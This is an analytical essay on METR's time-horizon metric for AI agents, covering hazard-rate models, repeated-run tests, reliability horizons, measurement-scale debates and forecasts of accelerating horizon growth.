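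Fergus (Gus) Hamilton tested the half-life idea with a curve that lets the hazard change. In the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull formula

success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where *s* sets the overall length scale. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, it falls, as the risk of death does after infancy.

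Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. At face value, these estimates imply that doubling a task's length makes it only 1.5 to 1.9 times as difficult for a leading model and 1.3 times as difficult for a person. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but *k* was not clearly related to model size. Hamilton suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models make random mistakes throughout.

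The Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models and METR's logistic for another seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. He wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve is more flexible. If hazards decline, agents do better than his earlier model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He also pointed out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic, and that it's impossible to tell from the data which is right.

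### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a declining hazard

A declining hazard in METR's data doesn't mean the hazard declines within any task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 90% and each hour of a hard task with probability 50%, so the hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
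|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

Most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, reaching 85% at three hours. As a result, the averages alone make the agent appear to become more reliable as it goes on. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, where the frail die first and the survivors seem to grow hardier.

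Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proved that any METR-style curve with a natural-log slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, at different rates. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise, if the tasks differ enough from one another. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, and a Weibull fit to the results still produced a *k* of 0.53. We should therefore expect values below 1, like Hamilton's, from tasks as varied as METR's, whether or not hazards decline.

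A slope above 1 would rule out constant hazards. Zhao estimates GPT-5's slope at 1.11 on the TH1 suite but 0.79 on TH1.1, so the estimate for the same model can fall on either side of 1 depending on the suite.

### Running the same task twice

METR's repeated runs contain information that the horizon curve leaves out. In the example, if the agent runs the same one-hour task twice, it passes both runs 81% of the time when the task is easy and 25% of the time when it is hard. The average is 53%, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. With a constant hazard, repeating a task and doubling its length both square the success rate, so the two averages are equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

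Now suppose that the hazard rises, so that each task's difficulty grows with the square of its length. Success rates on one-hour tasks are the same as before, but on two-hour tasks they fall to 66% for easy tasks and 6% for hard ones, an average of 36%. Two runs of a one-hour task still both succeed 53% of the time, but a single run now succeeds that often on tasks of 1.4 hours instead of two.

Zhao's test is to find this matching length for real agents. If it is twice the original length, the hazards are constant. A matching length shorter than that suggests rising hazards, and a longer one suggests declining hazards.

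The test assumes that repeated runs agree only because they share a task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes a simpler check of how far runs are from independent, which compares the rate at which all runs succeed with the single-run rate multiplied by itself. In the example these rates are 53% and 49%, and the gap comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. But runs can also agree because they share a prompt template or stored data, and that would make hazards appear to rise when they don't.

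### What METR's runs show

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval for the ratio lay entirely above 2. The analysis therefore provides no evidence of declining hazards, although it could have missed a real decline.

For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the ratio was usually below 2. Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of 1.45, with an interval from about 1.2 to 1.9. In Zhao's model, this means that doubling a task's length makes it 3.7 times as difficult for Opus 4.6, not twice. The interval runs from 2.1 to 11 times. The table gives the number of these stronger models for which the whole interval was below 2:

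| Data used | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with timed human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Comparing runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart, guards against temporary faults that affect a whole batch. The result holds up well under this check on the older suite. On the newer suite it disappears once Zhao leaves out tasks whose length METR estimated, so the evidence for current agents is weak. The difference could come from errors in the human times or from a different mix of tasks, and Zhao couldn't tell which.

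The conclusion also needs several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent once we allow for the task's difficulty, or at least runs from different batches are.
- Difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.
- METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs didn't depend on the results.
- METR's logistic curve describes average success correctly.
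- A two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because METR has never given an agent the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a ratio below 2 needn't mean that agents get worse as they work, because METR's longer tasks could be harder per minute. In either case, difficulty would grow faster than the time humans take, so a two-hour task would be more than twice as hard as a one-hour task.

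This affects any doubling time for difficulty. Suppose horizons in minutes double every 196 days. If the hazard is constant, the difficulty of tasks at the horizon, as judged by a fixed agent, also doubles every 196 days. For the same horizons, difficulty doubles every 327 days with Hamilton's *k* of 0.6 and about every 104 days with Zhao's central estimate for Opus 4.6.

### Four successes in four runs

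*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes capability, or success on a single attempt, from reliability, or consistent success over repeated attempts. One way to measure reliability is to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four.

Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) calculated four-run horizons from METR's runs and found that, averaged over models, they were 2.33 times shorter than ordinary 50% horizons on TH1 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. At these ratios, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a four-run horizon of about 25 minutes.

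This reduction is smaller than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard, because agents tend to pass or fail the same tasks every time. If tasks were equally hard, an agent would need an 84% success rate on each run, and with a slope of 0.8 the horizon would be eight times shorter. A mixture of constant hazards would make the horizon four times shorter, since four successes on a task are as likely as one success on a task four times as long. The measured factors are below 4 for the same reason that Zhao's ratios are below 2, and they depend on the same assumptions.

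Requiring a model to succeed in all four runs changes the doubling time only if newer models are more or less consistent than older ones. If they are more consistent, four-run horizons grow faster than ordinary ones.

### The same task at different lengths

Experiments that vary the length of a single task avoid comparing different tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best open model they tested, got all of the first fifteen turns right less than half the time.

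Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the hazard was rising. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they put into it, the more errors the model made later. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but not by the mistakes in it. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. o3 and GPT-5 also reason before answering, so their own earlier mistakes probably don't explain why Zhao's test points to rising hazards for them.

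Models that reason can still do worse than a constant hazard predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and four other models repeat one operation many times without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Success stayed near 100% up to a length of 7 to 344 operations, depending on the model and task, and then collapsed. Difficulty grew faster than length in all 19 combinations of model and task, and the data ruled out a constant hazard in each. But the researchers compared short problems with long ones and didn't track errors within a problem, so a long string may be harder from its first letter.

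*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) did track errors step by step. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records in a row. For each one, it had to increase a counter, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record before. It made no errors with the counter in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in copying codes and adding numbers stayed roughly level. Its error rate in recognizing repeated records rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

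Part of that rise came from the task, because some late records repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no more repeats late in the task than early on. It did, however, begin to mistake new records for old ones as the list grew. So even for the same model on the same run, difficulty can add up over a task's length for one kind of work and grow faster than that for another.

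Reducing errors on single steps may also help less on long tasks than it would if difficulty added up. If it did, halving the difficulty of each step would halve the difficulty of the whole chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained to insert items into data structures. Training on single insertions improved performance on single insertions but only marginally on chains of them, whereas training on chains improved both.

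All these tasks are repetitive, and a single mistake usually counts as failure. But METR's agents can run their code, notice a mistake and fix it. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. For an agent that fixes its mistakes, a two-hour task can be less than twice as hard as a one-hour task, so the repetitive tasks may exaggerate how fast difficulty grows in real work.

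Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points, and planting errors in some of the runs. Comparing results across the different lengths would show whether difficulty adds up within a task, and the planted errors would show how well agents recover. METR would need tasks with a checkable result at each cut-off point, which is easier to arrange for a series of program fixes than for a research project.

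## Whether twice the horizon means twice the capability

Test results alone can't show that an agent with twice the horizon is twice as capable. The most promising reason from outside the tests to think it is comes from the price of labour.

### The argument from labour

According to Thomas Kwa's note for METR, a horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a given success rate. Zero is meaningful on this scale because an agent with a horizon of zero replaces no labour. If this is right, an agent with a two-hour horizon replaces twice as much labour as one with a one-hour horizon, in the same sense that two hours of paid work are twice as much as one.

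Suppose an hour of work costs $60. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of the one-hour tasks it attempts, so it saves an average of $30 per attempt. An agent with a two-hour horizon saves an average of $60 per attempt at two-hour tasks, which is twice as much. The ratio is the same in any currency and at any success rate.

The first complication is that somebody has to check the agent's work. When Kwa and colleagues had agents fix issues in METR's own code, the maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to judge a submission. If every check takes that long, an attempt at a task as long as the agent's horizon saves half the task's length minus 3.5 minutes:

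| Horizon | Average saving per attempt |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | −1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 56.5 minutes |

Doubling a five-minute horizon turns a loss into a small gain, so the saving doesn't simply double. Doubling a one-hour horizon multiplies the saving by 2.1. The argument therefore still holds for long tasks, at least if checking takes a fixed time or a fixed share of the task's length.

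A bigger problem is that employers have tasks of many lengths, so the total labour an agent replaces depends on how many tasks there are of each length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up AI research, has a separate parameter for this, a "tail index" with a central value of 1.31. In the usual meaning of the term, the share of tasks longer than *t* is proportional to *t*^(−1.31), so each doubling of *t* cuts that share to 40% of what it was. If 60% of tasks are within an agent's horizon, doubling the horizon raises that to 84%, or 1.4 times as many tasks, and doubling it again raises it to 94%, only 1.1 times as many.

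The amount of labour also depends on the kind of work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world and roughly two hours for software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* fits a horizon of about 100 hours on labour-market tasks, but this doesn't mean that the models could take over 100 hours of somebody's job. Each task had to fit into a short written description, which excluded work that involves opening and editing files or repeated interaction with other people. The researchers don't claim that AI could rapidly automate all human work.

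The argument from labour supports the narrower claim that, for one kind of work and at the same success rate, an agent with twice the horizon can attempt single tasks that would cost about twice as much if a person did them.

### What a horizon of zero would mean

In METR's formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so an agent with *h* = 0 fails every task. METR's method cannot produce this value, because it estimates the logarithm of the horizon and zero has no logarithm. If an agent fails every task, a shorter horizon always fits its results better.

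An agent that solves some of the one-second tasks, the shortest in the suite, has a 50% horizon above zero. If it solves 60% of them, its horizon is longer than a second. If it solves 10%, the formula gives a horizon of 0.06 seconds at a slope of 0.8 (in natural logs). No person does any task that quickly, because reading the question takes longer, so the scale has a zero but no tasks near it.

At stricter thresholds, an agent can have a horizon of zero and still be very useful. For example, an agent that passes 98% of tasks of every length has a 99% horizon of zero.

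So zero minutes is a true zero for time, but we can't assume it means zero capability. Similarly, nobody could say that one thing was twice as hot as another until thermodynamics supplied an absolute zero. Gregory Lewis, whose essay argues that no current measure of AI capability has equal steps, thinks that measuring AI capability may require a theory of that kind.

### Six percentage points per doubling

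Lewis's main argument against the ratio reading starts from METR's raw scores. The share of tasks a model solves rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. A model that improves from 40% to 46% has roughly doubled its horizon, and so has one that improves from 60% to 66%. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore corresponds to steady gains in the score.

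The figure of 6 points follows almost entirely from how METR built the suite. Its tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of an agent's horizon moves it past another 6% of them (1/16.7).

The argument is a little weaker because the scores depend on how METR spread its tasks across lengths. If METR had spread them evenly in minutes, with as many between 10 and 11 hours as in the first hour, going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon would add about 3 points to the score, and going from 10 hours to 20 would add 33. The same agents would have the same horizons, but their scores would also rise faster and faster. A straight line in the scores is therefore no better evidence of steady progress than a curve in the horizons is of explosive progress.

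Lewis's second premise doesn't depend on the suite. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, and that a less able person needs a constant multiple of an abler person's time, as in van der Linden's model of exam times. A child who hasn't memorized the times tables takes far longer over 7 × 8 than an adult does. Lewis would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question that a mathematics PhD student can answer quickly, but we wouldn't normally conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time by equal factors, an agent that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential curve would then reflect how long tasks take people, and AI progress would be linear.

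One of METR's researchers has offered a reason for such a relationship. People tend to think of a complicated task as several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, a task five levels up takes 3^5 = 243 times as long.

Lewis's examples are persuasive about ability but less so about output. The maintainers who fixed METR's issues in 5 minutes instead of 80 may not be 16 times better programmers, but they get 16 times as much done in a day on that code. "Capability" can mean either ability or output, and whether the logarithm is appropriate depends on which meaning we choose.

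### A version step larger than all earlier progress

Lewis then argues that if capability were proportional to the horizon, one version step in early 2026 would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to the model before it, which he finds absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, so the step added 426 minutes, more than the entire horizon of Opus 4.5.

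Adjusting the scale by a constant factor doesn't help. If capability is any multiple of the horizon plus a constant, the later step is still larger. To shrink it, one has to bend the scale:

| If capability is proportional to | Opus 4.5 to 4.6, compared with all earlier progress |
|---|---|
| The horizon | 145% |
| The square root of the horizon | 57% |
| The logarithm, counted from GPT-2 | 10% |

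Lewis admits that the example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and the step to it is only 40% as large as all earlier progress when measured by 80% horizons. Alex Barry's correction for noisy task lengths, which lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 458 minutes, would by itself reduce the 145% to 56%. But Lewis also points out that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is larger than all earlier progress at both thresholds, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

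However, every quantity that doubles behaves this way. The latest doubling of the number of transistors on a chip added as many transistors as all the earlier doublings together, which doesn't make counting transistors absurd. This seems odd only when we call the quantity "capability", because we already have opinions about capability. Lewis's example shows that the horizon conflicts with those opinions. That is a reason not to call the horizon "capability", but the example can't show that the opinions are right.

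He accepts most of this. He thinks taking the logarithm is a matter of interpretive taste, because the numbers are consistent with either reading. Our intuitions might be logarithmic, as our perception of brightness and loudness roughly is. But people who insist on the exponential reading have to apply it to humans too. There would then be many orders of magnitude between a five-year-old and a mathematics PhD, and an AI system could be 100 times better than the average expert at something and still be far below the best human.

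### Money as the yardstick

One alternative is to measure economic value instead of capability, since money is on a ratio scale. Lewis thinks "can do tasks twice as long" is not a crazy proxy for "twice as productive", but still a loose one, like estimating a footballer's transfer value from his sprint speed.

Lewis's main evidence is that economic changes haven't followed the curve. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while AI went from making software engineers in METR's studies about 20% slower to making them, with many caveats, about 20% faster. Lewis thinks that coding agents have still transformed software engineering, but nothing in the chart marks when that happened. Perhaps earlier models were already good enough, and products and habits took time to catch up.

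He therefore prefers to look directly at economic figures, which he considers the least bad summary of what AI is doing. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. These figures have problems too, since AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially while the effect on employment is hard to make out. The price of an upgrade also depends on what competitors charge, so a model's economic value can halve overnight even if the model stays the same.

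### Equal steps from equal slopes

Item-response theory offers a scale that needs neither minutes nor money. If every agent's success curve has the same slope, we can choose units so that

log-odds of success = agent's ability − task's difficulty

Suppose three agents have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. On any task, going from the first agent to the second raises the natural log-odds of success by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from the second to the third does the same. We can therefore call the two steps equally big whichever task we pick, which means that ability is measured on an interval scale.

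If the slopes differ from agent to agent, the size of a step in ability depends on the task. One release might multiply the odds of success by 5 on short tasks and by 2 on long ones. METR found that a shared slope predicts held-out tasks better than separate slopes do, which supports treating the steps as equal. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates also closely match METR's horizons, which suggests that equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart are roughly equal steps of ability.

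But "twice as capable" has no meaning on this scale. If we add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, all predictions stay the same, but abilities of 2 and 4 become 12 and 14, so the second is no longer twice the first. Nguyen and Fithian describe the scale's zero and unit as arbitrary.

Odds have a true zero, so we could say instead that one agent has twice another's odds of success on every task. That claim is meaningful, but it differs from saying that the agent's horizon is twice as long. With a shared slope of 0.6 in natural logs, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and the horizon must be 3.2 times as long to double them.

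Lewis uses a homework example to show why odds don't settle the matter either. If he gets 6 questions out of 10 right and you get 4, his score is 1.5 times yours. His odds are 3 to 2 and yours are 2 to 3, so his odds are 2.25 times yours. Both ratios are correct, but they describe performance on these questions, not how many times better he is at maths. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a task's difficulty would also be a ratio quantity, but the evidence for a constant risk is weak, and difficulty is a different quantity from capability.

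### Michell's objection

Even the equal steps are open to challenge. Joel Michell, who taught psychometrics at the University of Sydney, has long complained that psychologists treat abilities as quantities without testing whether they are. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he argues that measuring an ability with an item-response model presupposes that the ability is a quantity. An ability might have only an order, like places in a race, and fitting the model would still produce numbers for it.

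His argument concerns where the distances come from. If an agent always passed tasks below its ability and always failed tasks above it, a pass would show only that its ability is at least as high as the task's difficulty. We would then learn only the order of abilities and difficulties. In reality, performance varies from run to run. Item-response models treat this variation as random error around the agent's ability, assume a shape for the error, and use that shape to turn success rates into distances.

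With the usual logistic distribution, success rates of 50%, 73% and 88% are one unit apart. With a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much fatter tails, the gaps are 0.9 and 1.7 units, so the second step is almost twice the first. Michell objects that psychometricians derive the measurements they most want from the shape of the error distribution, which is what they know least about.

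A good fit doesn't answer his objection, because a quantitative model can also fit data about something that has only an order. In one of his studies, he chose attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and the responses fitted a quantitative model almost perfectly. Test designers also tend to drop questions that fit badly.

He does think that the question is testable. Conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory, derives conditions that hold if two things combine by addition and can fail if they are merely ordered. Here are some made-up success rates for three agents on three kinds of task:

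| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Agent B | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Agent C | 30% | 60% | 70% |

The order is perfectly consistent, since C beats B and B beats A on every kind of task, and all three do better on easier tasks. Yet no abilities and difficulties can produce this table by subtraction:

- B on hard tasks (25%) does better than A on medium ones (20%), so B's lead over A is larger than the gap between medium and hard.
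- C on medium tasks (60%) does better than B on easy ones (55%), so C's lead over B is larger than the gap between easy and medium.
- Adding the two, C's lead over A must be larger than the gap between easy and hard, and C on hard tasks should do better than A on easy ones. But C gets 30% and A gets 50%.

This condition, called double cancellation, needs no assumption about the shape of the error. One could test it with METR's runs, but would have to pool tasks into groups, because six to eight runs per agent are too few to estimate the success rate on a single task well enough.

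Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defend item-response models. They point out that conjoint measurement is a theory for data without error, and real data always contain some. The version of item-response theory with equal slopes has the same additive structure with chance added, so Michell is criticizing a model closely related to the method he recommends. Researchers also regularly reject item-response models that fit badly. They can't test whether an ability is a quantity separately from the model's other assumptions, but the same is true of hypotheses throughout science.

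Michell replied that scientists can test one assumption at a time by taking the rest as given, and that psychometricians never test the assumption that abilities are quantities. When a model fits badly, the textbooks he examined attribute this to the questions or the number of abilities, and never mention that the ability might not be a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, repeated this criticism of modern item-response models.

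Time horizons withstand Michell's objection better than most psychological tests do. Comparing shared and separate slopes is a real test of additive structure, because the result could have gone against it. But METR made that comparison with logistic curves, as did Nguyen and Fithian, so they assumed the shape of the error, as Michell would expect. Nobody disputes that the time METR's baseliners take, in minutes, is a quantity. Michell's objection doesn't apply to the horizon in minutes, only to inferring an agent's ability from it.

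### Why twice the horizon doesn't halve the human work

Many people care about capability mainly because they want to know how much work AI will take over. But Kwa warns that twice the horizon needn't mean twice the automation.

Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon works through a 40-hour project, and a person steps in once an hour for 15 minutes, which takes 10 hours in total. An agent with a two-hour horizon needs help 20 times instead of 40. If each intervention still took 15 minutes, the person's time would halve to 5 hours. But by the time the agent gets stuck, it has written about twice as much code, the fault is more complicated, and the person knows less about what it has been doing. If each intervention now takes 25 minutes, the total is 8 hours 20 minutes, so doubling the horizon reduces the person's time by a factor of only 1.2.

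One METR researcher has likewise guessed that each doubling of the horizon makes a person about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer than the agent's horizon. At that rate, doubling a person's speed takes 3.8 doublings of the horizon, or about two years if horizons double every 196 days.

The speed-up from doubling the horizon won't be the same everywhere. Where failures have serious consequences, an agent may save almost no work until it is reliable enough, and then take over the task entirely. To convert horizons into a speed-up, Kwa says, METR would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand when they use an agent with a given horizon on a task of a given length. Measuring this would require screen recordings or detailed logs from coding software, and METR's task suite contains neither.

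For AI research the conversion is harder still. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a parameter, σ, for how well extra work on one research task can make up for less work on another. Its central value is 0.61, in a range from 0 (not at all) to 0.83. Suppose that AI does half of all research tasks instantly and in any quantity, and that the researchers all move to the other half. In the textbook version of such a model, research becomes 2^(1/(1 − σ)) times as fast. The same agents would therefore make research twice as fast if σ is 0, about 6 times as fast if it is 0.61 and about 59 times as fast if it is 0.83.

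Faster research wouldn't speed up horizon growth by the same factor either. In the model, 46% of horizon growth comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If work on algorithms went twice as fast while computing power grew as before, horizons would grow 1.46 times as fast, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 90 days rather than 65.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed. Benchmarks leave out two things that slow researchers down: unclear goals and the long wait to find out whether a new algorithm is really better. In a pilot study, forecasting experts estimated the probability that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did. They put it at only 18%, even assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Kwa and colleagues were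 more confident that automation would have at least some effect. They thought it likely that much AI research would be automated once horizons reach tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time to a one-month horizon.

### Infinite horizons

An AI system that succeeded at least half the time on every task human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If such a system is ever built, the doubling time must at some point shorten.

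Kwa and colleagues, who make this argument, add that an infinite horizon doesn't make a system arbitrarily capable. This counts against the ratio reading, because if capability were proportional to the horizon, a system that merely matched human experts would be infinitely capable. We could similarly rate chess programs by how long a grandmaster has to think per move to beat them. The rating would have climbed steadily until around the time of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then jumped to infinity, although the programs' play did not suddenly improve. A measure based on human time only works while machines are weaker than people.

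Another argument for faster doublings is that each one should require fewer new skills than the last. An agent that can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks must lack something that the longer tasks require. Going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many new skills, but going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes very few. If agents acquire skills at a steady rate, each doubling should therefore take less time than the last. But an agent can have a skill to varying degrees. Planning or memory could keep improving gradually for a long time, with longer tasks always requiring a little more.

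Whether a horizon can become infinite also depends on how task length is defined. METR times only successful attempts, which are rare for very hard tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years after generations of mathematicians had failed. METR's method would count that as a seven-year task, although hardly anybody could do it in a lifetime. An agent that completed half of all such tasks would have a horizon of seven years, but it might already match the best humans. Even if horizons must eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when, so we can't infer from it whether the next doubling will be quicker.

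The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, relies on the argument. The project expects the trend to "eventually shoot to infinity" and so prefers a faster-than-exponential curve. It admits that this is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizons, and it lets users choose an ordinary exponential or an even slower curve. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that sets how much easier each doubling becomes can move the first "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, from 2028 to 2050. One user who switched the effect off got 2042.

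A calculation shows why the dates are so sensitive. The time horizon doubled 13.1 times between GPT-2 in February 2019, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 293 minutes. The calculation assumes that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, and the length of the first doubling is set so that the curve passes through both models.

| Each doubling is shorter by | First doubling after Opus 4.5 | Horizon becomes infinite |
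|---|---|---|
| 0% | 189 days | never |
| 2% | 163 days | 2048 |
| 5% | 129 days | late 2032 |
| 10% | 83 days | early 2028 |

Results for the models in between suggest some acceleration, since horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. They don't determine the percentage, because a one-off jump in 2024 followed by steady growth would have produced much the same results so far. With steady growth the horizon would never become infinite, while with 10% acceleration it would within about two years of Opus 4.5.
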